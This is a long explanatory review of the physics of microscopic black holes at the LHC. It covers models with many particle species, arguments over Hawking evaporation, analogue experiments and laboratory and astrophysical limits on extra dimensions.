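In general relativity, a black hole with a radius of 1/Λ would weigh about 200,000 tonnes if N, the number of particle types, is 10³². Because it would radiate all of these types, it would evaporate in roughly the time light takes to cross it, too quickly to have a well-defined temperature. The ordinary description of black holes must therefore fail at this size, which is far larger than the Planck length. *Quantum Gravity in Species Regime* (Dvali, 2021) repeats this argument, which relies on the evaporation rate and does not require conserved charges.

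Dvali and Redi considered it natural for gravity to become strong at Λ, but they described an exception. In a version of the Randall–Sundrum model with one brane, gravity becomes five-dimensional at one energy and strong only at another, which can be much higher. A large number of species therefore makes black holes at the LHC possible but does not guarantee them.

### The running of Newton's constant

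Calmet, Hsu and Reeb (2008), in *Quantum gravity at a TeV and the renormalization of Newton's constant*, reached a similar number without using black holes. The strengths of the other forces change with energy, or "run", because of quantum fluctuations. Calmet and colleagues calculated the same effect for gravity:

1/G(μ) = 1/G(0) − Nμ²/(12π).

Here G(μ) is the strength of gravity at energy μ, and G(0) is the everyday value of Newton's constant. N is the total number of scalar particles (those without spin, such as the Higgs boson) and fermions (such as electrons and quarks) lighter than μ.

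The minus sign means that gravity grows stronger with energy. Fluctuations of each scalar or fermion field add to 1/G and so weaken gravity, much as virtual particles screen an electric charge. A long-distance measurement includes fluctuations of all wavelengths, but a measurement at energy μ includes only those with wavelengths shorter than about 1/μ, so the screening is weaker. Gauge bosons, the particles that carry forces, have the opposite effect.

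Gravity becomes strong at the energy Λ where G(Λ) = 1/Λ². Since 1/G(0) is M₄², the formula becomes

Λ² = M₄² − NΛ²/(12π), so N ≈ 12π M₄²/Λ².

For Λ = 1 TeV, M₄²/Λ² is 1.5 × 10³², and multiplying by 12π gives N = 5.6 × 10³³. Calmet and colleagues quote 10³² because they drop the numerical factors.

Almost all of the increase in gravity's strength occurs just below Λ. At half of Λ, gravity is only a third stronger than Newton's law predicts, and at 90 percent it is five times stronger. The crossover radius, beyond which a trapped hole would attract matter with ordinary gravity alone, is therefore about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ meters. For six flat extra dimensions and the same scale, it is more than 10⁻¹³ meters.

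### Production and invisible decay at the LHC

A four-dimensional hole of mass M has a horizon radius of 2M/Λ² in this model, so the disk formula gives a parton cross section of 4πM²/Λ⁴. For Λ = 1 TeV, Calmet and colleagues estimated a cross section of up to 100,000 femtobarns for quantum black holes. For semiclassical holes, which they assumed to start at about 3 TeV, they estimated 2,000 femtobarns, which would give 200,000 holes in 100 inverse femtobarns of data.

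*A review of Quantum Gravity at the Large Hadron Collider* (Calmet, 2010) compares such a hidden sector with extra-dimensional models. The cross sections below are in femtobarns for a fundamental scale of 1 TeV.

| Model | All quantum black holes | Semiclassical black holes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden species, no extra dimensions | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| ADD, six extra dimensions | 10 million | 32,000 |
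| RS | 1.9 million | 151 |

The semiclassical figures are based on a minimum black-hole mass of three times the fundamental scale, or five times for the Randall-Sundrum (RS) model, which Calmet calls very optimistic. Even so, the model without extra dimensions would produce many black holes if its scale were this low.

Detectors might miss most of the black holes' energy. The Hawking radiation would include more than 10³⁰ hidden types of particle for each of the roughly one hundred known types, so Calmet and colleagues expected thermal holes to decay almost entirely into particles that no detector can see. But most holes would inherit color or electric charge from the partons, and hidden particles cannot carry these away. The typical event would therefore contain one or two energetic jets, or a charged lepton, and a lot of missing energy.

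Dvali and Redi predicted instead that the LHC's black holes would decay mainly into known particles. If two partons readily form a hole of mass Λ, the hole must decay back into them at a rate of about Λ. If it decayed equally fast into each of 10³² hidden species, the total rate would be 10³² times higher, and the hole would be too short-lived to exist as an object. If every rate were tiny, the hole could last longer, but partons could hardly form it, and gravity would not be strong. They concluded that the lightest holes temporarily retain information about the species that made them.

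Calmet and colleagues replied that hidden decays would certainly be forbidden if each new particle carried a conserved charge, but that postulating so many new symmetries was unattractive. But Dvali and Redi's argument from decay rates does not depend on those symmetries, and it applies to the light holes that would be most common. Calmet and colleagues accepted that such holes might decay visibly. In Calmet's later review, holes that produce missing energy by decaying into the hidden sector account for only 744 of the 100,000 femtobarns, because only holes without color or electric charge decay this way.

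In either case the holes would evaporate. Hidden species would only speed up evaporation, because each one gives the hole another way to lose energy. Dvali and Redi (2009), in *Phenomenology of 10³² Dark Sectors*, calculate that with 10³² hidden copies of the photon, a black hole left over from the early universe would need a mass of about 10²³ kilograms, slightly more than the Moon's, to survive until today.

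### Whether many species amount to extra dimensions

The ADD model already contains an enormous number of species. Its Kaluza–Klein gravitons have masses spaced about 1/R apart, where R is the radius of the extra dimensions, so with n dimensions about (M_D R)ⁿ of them are lighter than M_D. If N is this number, the ADD relation between the Planck scales becomes

M₄² ≈ M_D² (M_D R)ⁿ = N M_D²,

which is the species bound at its limit. For M_D = 1 TeV, N is about 10³² without numerical factors and 6 × 10³⁰ in Giudice and colleagues' convention. Dvali therefore treats large extra dimensions as a special case of a theory with many species, and Calmet and colleagues also noted that the numbers match.

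The match does not hold for the two-brane RS model, where gravity becomes strong with only a few strongly interacting gravitons in the LHC's range.

*Nature of Microscopic Black Holes and Gravity in Theories with Particle Species* (Dvali, 2008) found that many particle species can make gravity behave as if extra dimensions existed. The smallest black holes must preferentially radiate the species that formed them, while very large ones must radiate all light species equally, as in general relativity, so there must be a crossover size R below which holes no longer follow Einstein's theory. If N identical copies of the Standard Model are arranged symmetrically, so that each has near and distant neighbors, the horizon radius depends on the hole's mass as it would with n flat extra dimensions.

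Here n describes how the copies are related, and it need not be a whole number. The crossover size is N^(1/n)/Λ, so with 10³² copies and Λ = 1 TeV, n = 2.5 gives about a micrometer. Dvali required n to exceed about 2, because otherwise experiments would have shown gravity departing from Newton's law at distances of a fraction of a millimeter.

As a hole grew, it would reach more of the neighboring copies and lose part of its energy to them. The share that stays in our copy is about (Λ/M)^(n/(n+1)), or about a quarter for a 5 TeV hole with Λ = 1 TeV and n = 6. In the ADD model, most of the energy would stay on our brane.

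A different arrangement of the copies removes the resemblance to extra dimensions. Dvali and Redi considered a symmetry that allows any two copies to be exchanged, so all the copies are equally distant from one another. Placing 10³² such points in a geometric space would take 10³² − 1 dimensions, so the geometric picture no longer helps. Gravity then follows Newton's law down to distances of about 1/Λ, where it abruptly becomes strong.

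Whether extra dimensions are necessary therefore depends partly on what counts as an extra dimension. No calculation requires postulating new directions in space, but some models without them have nearly the same force law and the same black holes as models with them.

Evidence against large extra dimensions would not rule out strong gravity from hidden species. Stars can emit Kaluza–Klein gravitons directly, and the energy that supernovae would lose this way gives some of the strongest limits on the ADD model. But ordinary particles can produce hidden copies only by exchanging a graviton, which is so rare that Dvali and Redi found no limit from stars.

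### Objections to the four-dimensional models

Anber and Donoghue (2011), in *On the running of the gravitational constant*, argued that Newton's constant does not run in any useful sense. A running constant should capture the main quantum corrections to many different processes. They examined several gravitational processes and found that the corrections differ in size and sign, so no single G(μ) fits them all. Terms proportional to the square of a cutoff energy, like the one Calmet and colleagues used to obtain their formula, disappear from predictions expressed in terms of the measured value of G. *A Critique of the Asymptotic Safety Program* (2019) raises a similar objection to the idea that gravity makes electric charge run.

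This is a serious objection to the formula, but it does not remove the energy scale. Dvali and Redi also estimated how N species change graviton exchange, using a part of the correction that does not depend on the cutoff. That part becomes as large as the uncorrected exchange at about M₄/√N. Perturbation theory, which calculates successive small corrections, therefore fails near the same energy even if G does not run.

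Calmet in turn objected that quantum gravity might not conserve the charges that Dvali's proof relies on. Dvali had chosen a type of charge that should be protected, however, and his later argument does not use charges. The proof also counts gauge bosons like any other species, whereas in the running of G each one cancels four scalars or fermions. This difference is large for copies of the Standard Model. With 4 scalars, 45 fermions and 12 gauge bosons, each copy contributes 4 + 45 − 48 = 1 to the running. By that formula, 10³² copies would lower Λ only to about 7.5 TeV, leaving the LHC little or no energy to spare for making black holes.

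Another objection concerns unitarity, the requirement that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. *On the unitarity of linearized General Relativity coupled to matter* (2010) finds that a theory with a hidden sector of 10³² scalars or fermions violates unitarity below 1 TeV. A pair of particles can turn into a pair of any other species by exchanging a graviton, and the total probability grows with both the energy and the number of species. In *Unitarity bounds on low scale quantum gravity*, Atkins and Calmet (2010) found the same problem in the ADD model, where the calculation fails at 561 GeV with 10³² Kaluza–Klein gravitons. They concluded that evidence of whatever new physics restores unitarity, such as particles being extended strings, would appear at the LHC before any black holes.

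The two scales are close, however. According to Atkins and Calmet's formulas for a large hidden sector, unitarity is violated at 73 percent of Λ if all the species are fermions and at 56 percent if they are scalars. Estimates of Λ are uncertain by more than that. *Entropy Bound and Unitarity of Scattering Amplitudes* (2020) interprets the species scale as the energy at which scattering reaches the unitarity limit, so the violation may simply mark the start of strong gravity. The objection also applies to models with extra dimensions, so it gives no reason to prefer them.

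Atkins and Calmet found one exception, which needs a single new scalar particle instead of 10³². If this particle interacts extremely strongly with the curvature of spacetime, it can lower Λ through the same running of G. For Λ = 1 TeV, unitarity would require the particle to be so light that it would carry a new force across about a centimeter, which experiments rule out. The lowest Λ that avoids this conflict is 14 TeV, the LHC's full design energy. Two colliding partons never carry all of that energy, so this model would not produce black holes at the LHC.

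The hidden-species models also have a cosmological problem, because every new field contributes to the energy of empty space, which astronomers measure to be very small. Calmet and colleagues therefore needed nearly equal numbers of new bosons and fermions, whose contributions have opposite signs. The models do not explain why there should be 10³² species.

### The species scale in recent research

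Physicists now use the species bound widely, mostly for purposes unrelated to colliders. They usually call M₄/√N the *species scale*. *Some Properties and Uses of the Species Scale* (2026) treats it as the energy at which quantum gravity becomes important in string theory. *Scalar potential bounds on one-parameter Calabi-Yau threefolds with fluxes* (2026) uses it to limit how fast the universe can expand before a cosmological model becomes unreliable. In string theory, the species are often Kaluza–Klein particles, for which *Supersymmetry, Large Extra Dimensions and the Gravitino Conjecture* (2026) links the species scale to the higher-dimensional Planck scale, as Dvali did for the ADD model.

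Other applications involve far fewer species than it would take to lower the scale of strong gravity to a TeV. *GUT Color-Triplet Around the Corner* (2026) considers grand unified theories, which combine the nongravitational forces into one. These theories contain between a hundred and a thousand species, enough to lower the scale by a factor of 10 to 30. That leaves it more than ten trillion times too high for the LHC.

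The proposal of 10³² copies still appears in surveys of possible new physics. *Black Hole Evaporation Beyond the Standard Model of Particle Physics* (Baker and Thamm, 2022) lists it but studies a related model, Nnaturalness, instead. That model needs fewer copies, and the energy at which gravity becomes strong can stay above 10⁷ GeV, about 700 times the LHC's design energy.

The value of the species scale remains unsettled. *Kaluza-Klein tower thresholds and scheme dependence of the species scale* (2026) compares two definitions, one based on when quantum corrections to the graviton become large and the other on the size of corrections to Einstein's equations. It notes that a physical limit requires further information, such as from calculations of particle scattering. A factor of two in the scale makes little difference to most work in string theory, but it could determine whether the LHC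 would produce black holes often or be unable to produce them.

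## Whether microscopic black holes evaporate

A black hole made at the LHC would be harmless if it lost mass faster than it absorbed matter, whatever had made gravity strong enough to form it. Hawking's theory predicts that it would vanish within about 10⁻²⁶ seconds. But nobody has observed Hawking radiation from a black hole, and the original derivation has a well-known weak step. Physicists have also proposed several ways in which evaporation might slow down or stop, so the safety question is whether any of them would let the black hole absorb matter at least as fast as it lost mass.

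### Temperature and lifetime

Quantum fields fluctuate even in empty space. *Some considerations on BEC analogue black holes* (2025) describes Hawking radiation as the conversion of these fluctuations into pairs of real particles near the horizon. One particle escapes and the other falls into the black hole. The infalling particle has negative energy as measured from far away, so the black hole loses mass.

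With n extra dimensions and a horizon radius r, the temperature T is (n + 1)/(4πr), in units where ħ, c and Boltzmann's constant equal 1. Ettengruber and Kühnel (2025), in *Micro Black Hole Dark Matter*, give the rate of mass loss as

dM/dt = −αT²,

where α depends on which particles the hole can emit and usually lies between 1 and 100. The radius is proportional to M^(1/(n+1)), so lighter holes are hotter and the lifetime τ depends on the initial mass as

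τ ∝ M^((n+3)/(n+1)).

Doubling the mass multiplies the lifetime by 8 in ordinary gravity, by 3.2 with two extra dimensions and by 2.4 with six.

Extra dimensions can make a black hole of a given mass last much longer. Ettengruber and Kühnel calculate that a 10,000-tonne black hole would last about 400 seconds in ordinary gravity. With two extra dimensions and a fundamental scale of 10 TeV, it would last 10²¹ seconds, more than a thousand times the age of the universe. But a black hole made at the LHC would be about 10³⁰ times lighter than that.

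Koch and colleagues estimate that such a hole emits one particle in about the time light takes to cross its radius, which gives a mass loss rate of (n + 1)/(4r²). At this rate, a 5 TeV hole with six extra dimensions (n = 6) and a Planck scale of 1 TeV would last 2 × 10⁻²⁷ seconds under Dimopoulos and Landsberg's definition of that scale and 2 × 10⁻²⁶ seconds under Giddings and Thomas's. Light travels less than a hundredth of a proton's radius in the longer of these times.

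Koch and colleagues also compared this loss with the rate at which a newly formed hole could absorb matter. For a 10 TeV hole and a fundamental scale of 1 TeV, the loss is at least thirty orders of magnitude faster than the absorption, for any number of extra dimensions. The hole could grow only if the radiation were weaker by a factor of about 10³⁰.

### Why nothing would protect the hole from decay

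A more general argument for decay does not use Hawking's calculation. Giddings told the journalist who asked about stable holes that a heavy object decays unless a conserved quantity prevents it. The electron, for example, cannot decay because electric charge is conserved and no lighter particle carries it. Giddings and Mangano point out that a hole made from two partons carries no conserved charge that ordinary matter lacks. Light particles can therefore carry away all of the hole's conserved charges.

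The hole's mass is at most about ten times the fundamental Planck scale M_D, so the only natural time scale for its decay is ħ/(M_D c²), or roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds. A much longer lifetime would require a very small factor that suppresses the decay, and Giddings and Mangano see no source for one.

The estimate of the hole's lifetime is less secure than the argument that it must decay. No conservation law protects uranium-238 either, yet it lasts for billions of years because the particles it emits must tunnel through a barrier, which has an exponentially small probability. Nobody has found such a barrier for a black hole. If a barrier suppressed the decay by e^(−S), where S is the entropy, a hole with an entropy of 27 would last 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, about 5 × 10¹¹ times longer than without it. The decay would still be some eighteen orders of magnitude faster than growth. This barrier is invented,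 but the calculation shows that exponential suppression has a limited effect when the entropy is small.

Dvali and Redi argue that a black hole must decay back into partons as readily as partons form it. Their argument supports the estimate of a short lifetime for the lightest holes, with or without extra dimensions.

### The trans-Planckian problem

Hawking's derivation is weakest in its account of where the escaping waves come from. Light loses energy as it climbs away from a horizon, so a wave that reaches a distant observer must have started with a much higher frequency. Jacobson (2026), in *The trans-Planckian problem and gravitational interactions*, calculates that for a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the frequency of a wave traced back toward the horizon rises by a factor of about e^(100,000) for each second of the distant observer's time. The wavelength soon becomes far shorter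 than the Planck length, where no established theory applies.

Hawking assumed that ordinary quantum field theory and relativity still hold there. Jacobson writes that this assumption "doesn't pass the smell test". *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?* (2025) also concludes that we should not expect to trust the derivation in this regime. Adam Helfer argued in 2003 that there was no compelling theoretical case for or against the radiation.

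In 2005 William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold identified three conditions under which unknown short-distance physics would leave Hawking's result nearly unchanged. Any departure from relativity must be tied to the frame of a freely falling observer. The shortest waves must start in their lowest-energy state, and their surroundings must change slowly compared with the waves' oscillations. Unruh and Schützhold also gave examples that violate these conditions and produce very different radiation. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) points out that their result supports Hawking radiation only if there is evidence that real black holes meet the conditions.

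One reply is to derive the radiation without using short waves. Steven Christensen and Stephen Fulling did this in the 1970s with the trace anomaly, a known quantum correction to the energy and pressure of a field in curved spacetime. Giddings and Mangano explain that in two dimensions, this correction and conservation of energy determine the flow of energy away from the hole. The method also requires that an observer falling in find nothing singular at the horizon. Others have since extended it to higher dimensions.

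Another reply is to repeat the calculation with the short-distance physics changed so that the problematic waves never exist. *Hawking radiation with dispersion* (2026) reports that many theoretical studies of this kind have confirmed that the radiation is robust. But Ho, Kawai and Shao (2024), in *UV Effects and Short-Lived Hawking Radiation*, object that such studies usually establish only the radiation's temperature. Most do not check whether its intensity stays the same over time, which determines whether a hole disappears.

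A full solution would explain what replaces the very short waves. Jacobson reviews an attempt by Renaud Parentani, who proposed that these short waves interact so strongly through gravity with infalling waves that they cease to exist as separate waves. Parentani's calculation suggested that this happens, but he had to impose an energy cutoff by hand, and Jacobson describes the work as tentative and incomplete.

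A black hole made at the LHC would have a radius at most a few times the fundamental length, so unknown physics could change its radiation from the start. For such a hole, this is a greater difficulty than tracing waves back in time. Hawking's formula is therefore a rough guide, and the case for rapid decay depends more on the general argument that nothing prevents the hole from decaying.

### What laboratory analogues have measured

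In 1981 Unruh proposed studying Hawking radiation in fluids. If a fluid speeds up until it flows faster than sound, sound waves beyond that point cannot travel back upstream, just as light cannot leave a black hole. The equation for the sound waves has the same form as that for a field near a horizon, so the fluid should emit Hawking radiation as sound.

Steinhauer (2015), in *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement*, reported Hawking radiation in the form of sound waves from a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms share a single quantum state. He reported that quantum fluctuations triggered the emission and that the sound waves on the two sides of the horizon were entangled, as Hawking's theory predicts for the particles a black hole emits and their partners inside the horizon. *Questioning the recent observation of quantum Hawking radiation* (2016)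 raised "severe doubts" about the published evidence.

Steinhauer's group then improved the equipment and, in *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature* (Muñoz de Nova, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018), reported running the experiment 7,400 times with a condensate of 8,000 rubidium atoms. The atoms flowed over a step made with a laser and sped up from 0.23 to 0.90 millimeters per second, while the speed of sound fell from 0.52 to 0.31. The group compared density fluctuations on the two sides, because few processes other than Hawking radiation would correlate them. With no adjustable parameters, the correlations matched a thermal spectrum at 0.35 billionths of a kelvin, the temperature theory predicts from the flow.

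*Circulation and operational sparsity of analogue Hawking radiation in rotating acoustic horizons* (2026) lists a later experiment that tested whether the emission stays constant over time. The evidence has grown, but as of October 2026 *Spontaneous Hawking Radiation from Dynamical Black-Hole Formation in Quantum Spin Systems* (2026) still describes the interpretation of the condensate experiments as under discussion.

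Other groups use light. Procopio, Aguero-Santacruz and colleagues (2026), in *Backreaction of stimulated Hawking radiation in an optical analogue*, sent an intense pulse through 7 millimeters of glass fiber. The pulse changes the speed of light in the glass, and its front acts as a horizon for a weaker probe pulse. They detected the ultraviolet partner waves that the theory predicts. They also found signs that the emission alters the intense pulse, much as a black hole's radiation should reduce its mass, although they could not exclude other optical effects. The probe stimulated this radiation, whereas the radiation that would make a black hole evaporate is spontaneous. *Dissipative Effects in Transmission Line Analogues of Hawking Radiation* (2026) mentions another fiber experiment in which the stimulus was a single photon.

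*Analogue Hawking radiation in nonlinear quantum optics* (2026) attributes the Hawking effect to how waves move near a horizon, which is why a fluid or a fiber can reproduce it. These experiments support that part of the theory. They also suggest that the effect can survive in a medium whose short-distance structure is very unlike smooth spacetime. But they do not test gravity, and the atoms in a condensate cannot show how spacetime behaves at the Planck length.

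Physicists and philosophers disagree about how much the analogues count as evidence. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) argues that a condensate can plausibly stand in for an astrophysical black hole, so the experiments confirm the theory in the same way as conventional ones. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) uses a probabilistic model and finds that the support levels off, so that under plausible starting assumptions even a very wide range of analogues would not conclusively confirm that black holes radiate. The paper also quotes the physicist Daniel Harlow's harsher view that such experiments "won't teach us anything about black holes".

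The experiment is also limited as evidence about the LHC because Muñoz de Nova and colleagues deliberately kept the temperature low enough for the condensate to behave as a smooth fluid. A black hole with a mass of a few times M_D, however, would be close in size to the length at which the smooth description of spacetime fails.

### Proposals for slower evaporation

The thermal formula is a poor guide to a collider hole, which may lose a large share of its mass in a single emission. Casadio and Harms, in *Can black holes and naked singularities be detected in accelerators?*, a 2001 paper, corrected for this with a microcanonical calculation, which keeps the total energy fixed. The probability of emitting a particle of energy ω then depends on how many internal states the hole has before and after, through the factor

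e^(S(M − ω) − S(M)).

With six flat extra dimensions, Casadio and Harms found that a hole near 1 TeV radiates about 10⁻¹⁰ times as fast as the thermal formula predicts. A hole would quickly shrink to about 6 TeV and then take about 10⁻¹⁷ seconds to reach 1 TeV. This result concerns holes of low entropy, since their formula gives an entropy of about 14 for a mass of 10 TeV. The suppression would have to be twenty orders of magnitude stronger for a hole to grow.

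Hossenfelder, Hofmann and colleagues used the same approach in their 2001 paper, *Quasi-stable black holes at the large hadron collider*. They found that a 10 TeV hole with more than five extra dimensions would last at least 3 × 10⁻²² seconds. "Quasi-stable" is a relative term, because light travels only about a thousandth of an atom's width in that time. The two estimates differ by a factor of 30,000, which shows how uncertain such calculations are near the fundamental scale.

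Casadio and Harms obtained a far longer lifetime, more than 10⁹ seconds (about thirty years), in a model with one warped extra dimension. Rainer Plaga later built a disaster scenario on this result. But Casadio and Harms calculated the entropy by dividing the horizon's area by the square of the four-dimensional Planck length, and in the case they evaluated, their formulas imply an entropy of about 10³² for a 1 TeV hole. If gravity is strong at a TeV, one would expect an entropy closer to 1. They also set the overall rate by matching it to the thermal formula for a hole more than 10³² times heavier and extrapolating down to a TeV. These objections are inferences from their equations, but they make the thirty-year figure weak evidence for a long-lived hole at the LHC.

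Evaporation might also stop before the hole is gone and leave a stable remnant. Hossenfelder and colleagues suggested this for masses below the fundamental scale, provided that statistical mechanics still applies there. In 2005 Benjamin Koch, Marcus Bleicher and Hossenfelder studied how remnants with masses near that scale might appear in the LHC's detectors. Such a remnant would have even lower entropy than the original hole.

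A stable remnant may be unable to grow. If holes above the remnant mass radiate, a remnant that absorbed a particle would radiate the extra energy away. A growing hole would have to be stable at every mass it reached, including those far above the fundamental scale. In their later safety paper, Koch and colleagues wrote that they knew of no scientific work predicting that remnants are stable at such masses.

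Some models inspired by string theory would stop the radiation much earlier. Ho and colleagues argue that it ends around the scrambling time,

t ≈ (2r/c) log(r²/ℓ²),

where ℓ is the Planck length. After this time, the waves that become Hawking radiation trace back to wavelengths far below ℓ. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the scrambling time is about 3 milliseconds, while evaporation would take about 10⁶⁷ years, so the hole would keep almost all its mass.

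In *Macroscopic Black-Hole Remnants in a Nonlocal Field Theory*, Cheng, Ho and Shao (2026) reached the same conclusion with a wave equation that imitates how string theory weakens interactions at very high energies. In their model, the collapsing matter does not affect the shortest waves, so the process that creates Hawking particles stops. They note that most other changes to short-distance physics leave the radiation essentially intact. *Exponentially Long Evaporation of Noncommutative Black Hole* (2026) instead assumes that positions in spacetime obey an uncertainty relation, and finds that evaporation takes exponentially long.

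Ho and colleagues, like Cheng and colleagues, derive their results for black holes much larger than the Planck length. Applied to a 5 TeV hole with an entropy of 27, the scrambling-time formula gives about 10⁻²⁶ seconds, roughly the hole's entire expected lifetime. The models do not cover holes this small, so this estimate cannot show how much of the hole would be left. The models show that theorists still dispute the fate of large black holes, but they do not predict a stable black hole at the LHC.

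### The memory burden

The most active recent proposal comes from Dvali and co-workers, who argue that the information stored in a black hole slows its decay. In Dvali's picture, a hole consists mainly of many low-energy gravitons, which supply nearly all its mass. They also allow many other kinds of excitation to store information using almost no energy. As the hole evaporates, the number of gravitons falls and storing the same information takes more energy. This creates a force against further decay, called the memory burden, which peaks by the time the hole has lost half its mass.

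After that, the decay rate falls by a factor of S^k, where k is a whole number that nobody has established. *New Mass Window for Primordial Black Holes as Dark Matter* (2024) gives the remaining lifetime as about

t ≈ S^(1+k) r/c.

For an astrophysical black hole, S is enormous and the effect can be too. The table applies the formula to the two versions of a 5 TeV hole with six extra dimensions. Using the formula for holes this small is an inference, because the theory concerns objects that store a great deal of information.

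| Exponent k | Entropy 8, radius 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ m | Entropy 27, radius 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no memory burden) | 5 × 10⁻²⁷ s | 6 × 10⁻²⁶ s |
| 1 | 4 × 10⁻²⁶ s | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ s |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ s | 4 × 10⁻²³ s |

For the hole with an entropy of 27 to last one second, k would have to be at least 18. Ettengruber and Kühnel use k = 2. Their formula for two extra dimensions gives a lifetime of about 5 × 10⁻²³ seconds for a 14 TeV hole and a fundamental scale of 1 TeV.

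They were interested in dark matter and asked how light a black hole from the early universe could be and still exist today. With two extra dimensions, the minimum is about 10¹⁴ GeV, some seven billion times the energy of an LHC collision. In their example with many particle species instead of extra dimensions, it is about 10³⁰ GeV. *Micron-sized Extra Dimensions and Primordial Black Holes* (2026) combines the memory burden with near-extremal holes, which carry almost the maximum possible charge or rotation, and finds that some lighter than a gram could survive until today. But one gram is about 4 × 10¹⁹ times the mass equivalent of an LHC collision.

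*The fast, the slow and the merging* (2025) notes that after a burdened hole sheds a substantial part of its remaining mass, its evaporation might slow further, or an instability might destroy it. Either way, the proposal assumes that the hole first radiates much as Hawking predicted, so it does not support the idea of a collider hole that never radiates.

### Rössler's claim that black holes never evaporate

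In 2008 Otto Rössler, a biochemist at the University of Tübingen known for work on chaos theory, argued that black holes cannot evaporate. In the standard coordinates for a simple black hole, light takes an infinite time to travel from the horizon to a distant observer. Rössler took this to mean that the horizon is infinitely far away, and concluded that Hawking radiation could never escape.

The relativists Domenico Giulini and Hermann Nicolai replied that Rössler had misunderstood general relativity. The infinite time depends on a choice of coordinates. The distance to the horizon measured with rulers is finite, and a falling observer crosses the horizon in a finite time by their own clock. Ho and colleagues show that the horizon is smooth in coordinates suited to such an observer. If Rössler's infinite distance were taken literally, it would also prevent matter from reaching the horizon,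 so the hole could not grow.

Hawking's calculation already accounts for the delay that Rössler thought would prevent the radiation, and the delay helps produce it. Intervals of a falling observer's time near the horizon correspond to exponentially longer intervals for a distant observer. Ho and colleagues call this relation "the single most crucial equation for Hawking radiation".

### What a stable, neutral hole would require

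A dangerous hole would probably have to lose its electric charge without losing its mass. Ordinary matter slows charged holes, so if they were stable, some produced by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun. A tiny charged hole should neutralize itself through the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of particles from the vacuum. But Giddings and Mangano point out that this relies on the same kind of quantum effect as Hawking radiation, and they know of no concrete theory in which the hole neutralizes but does not evaporate.

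Extra dimensions can make a black hole possible at the LHC and change its lifetime, but it would be dangerous only if both Hawking's result and the general argument for rapid decay failed by an enormous factor. The same is true in models with strong gravity and no extra dimensions. Giddings and Mangano considered the case for decay very strong, but thought the prospect of making black holes on Earth called for an independent check. So they assumed that the holes do not evaporate and calculated what a stable one would do.

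## Laboratory, astrophysical and cosmic-ray limits on extra dimensions

In most models, the LHC could make black holes only if extra dimensions lower the fundamental Planck scale, M_D, to a few TeV. Nobody has found such dimensions. Besides searching for black holes, physicists have measured gravity at short distances, checked whether stars lose energy to gravitons, and looked for energy that disappears from LHC collisions. For flat dimensions of equal size, these tests now put M_D too high for the LHC to make black holes that decay thermally, but most of the limits don't apply to warped dimensions.

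### Torsion balances

The ADD proposal gave experimenters a reason to test Newton's law below a millimeter. *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r² Law* (Lee, Adelberger and colleagues, 2020) reports a torsion-balance test at the University of Washington that reached a separation of 52 micrometers, the smallest so far in such a test and less than the width of a typical hair.

Their instrument has two thin, facing platinum disks, each about 5 centimeters across. Each disk has two patterns of holes, which repeat 18 and 120 times around it. One disk hangs from an 83-centimeter fiber, while the other turns steadily beneath it. As the holes and solid metal pass below, gravity pulls the hanging disk slightly one way and then the other, so it twists back and forth 18 and 120 times for each turn of the lower disk. An optical instrument measures the angle. A gold-coated metal foil between the disks blocks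 electric forces that would otherwise overwhelm the signal.

An extra dimension would change the gravitational potential energy between two small masses to approximately

V(r) = V_N(r) [1 + α e^(−r/R)],

where V_N is the Newtonian value, R is the radius of the dimension, and α is between 2 and 3 for a single dimension. The extra attraction fades exponentially beyond R, so the disks have to come nearly as close together as the dimension is large. Lee and colleagues varied the gap from 52 micrometers to 3 millimeters. After a correction of about 1 percent for the weak magnetism of platinum, Newton's law fitted the data very well. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that the largest extra dimension has a radius below 30 micrometers. Vibrations kept them from using a smaller gap.

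For two equal extra dimensions, a radius of 30 micrometers corresponds to an M_D of 4.0 TeV. *Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* reported in 2003 that earlier experiments had already excluded the original ADD example of two extra dimensions and a scale of 1 TeV. The limit on the radius for two equal dimensions was then 130 micrometers, according to *Sub-millimeter Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-square Law*, by Hoyle, Kapner and colleagues.

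Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki (2026), in *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law*, give a stronger limit of 6.6 TeV for two extra dimensions, based on an experiment at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China whose smallest gap was 210 micrometers. Their limit corresponds to a radius of 11 micrometers, but they apply the steeper force law at distances many times larger than that, where the exponential formula applies instead if the dimensions are compact. That formula gives a change of less than a millionth in the force at 210 micrometers, far too small for the experiment to detect. The limit of 4.0 TeV is therefore safer.

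### Energy loss from supernova 1987A

Stars and colliders can test much smaller dimensions because they have enough energy to produce Kaluza–Klein gravitons, the heavier gravitons that extra dimensions imply. In a flat model, the probability of producing any one of them is proportional to 1/M₄², where M₄ is the four-dimensional Planck mass. But a process with energy E can produce about (ER)ⁿ different ones, so the total rate is proportional to

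(ER)ⁿ/M₄² ≈ Eⁿ/M_D²⁺ⁿ.

The best stellar test comes from a supernova observed in 1987 in a small neighboring galaxy. When the core of a massive star collapses, it forms a neutron star with a temperature of up to about 50 MeV, or 6 × 10¹¹ kelvins. Neutrinos carry away most of the heat over about ten seconds, because the matter is dense enough to impede even them. Gravitons would escape at once, and if they had carried away much of the core's energy, the neutrino burst recorded on Earth would have been shorter. Physicists usually require the extra loss to be below 10¹⁹ ergs per gram per second, a criterion based on simulations of other hypothetical particles.

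Hannestad and Raffelt (2003), in *Supernova and neutron-star limits on large extra dimensions reexamined*, calculated the emission from collisions between neutrons. Their limits on the radius are 0.96 micrometers for two extra dimensions and 1.1 nanometers for three. The corresponding limits on the fundamental scale are 8.9 and 0.66 TeV in their convention, or 22 and 2.0 TeV for M_D as Giudice and colleagues define it.

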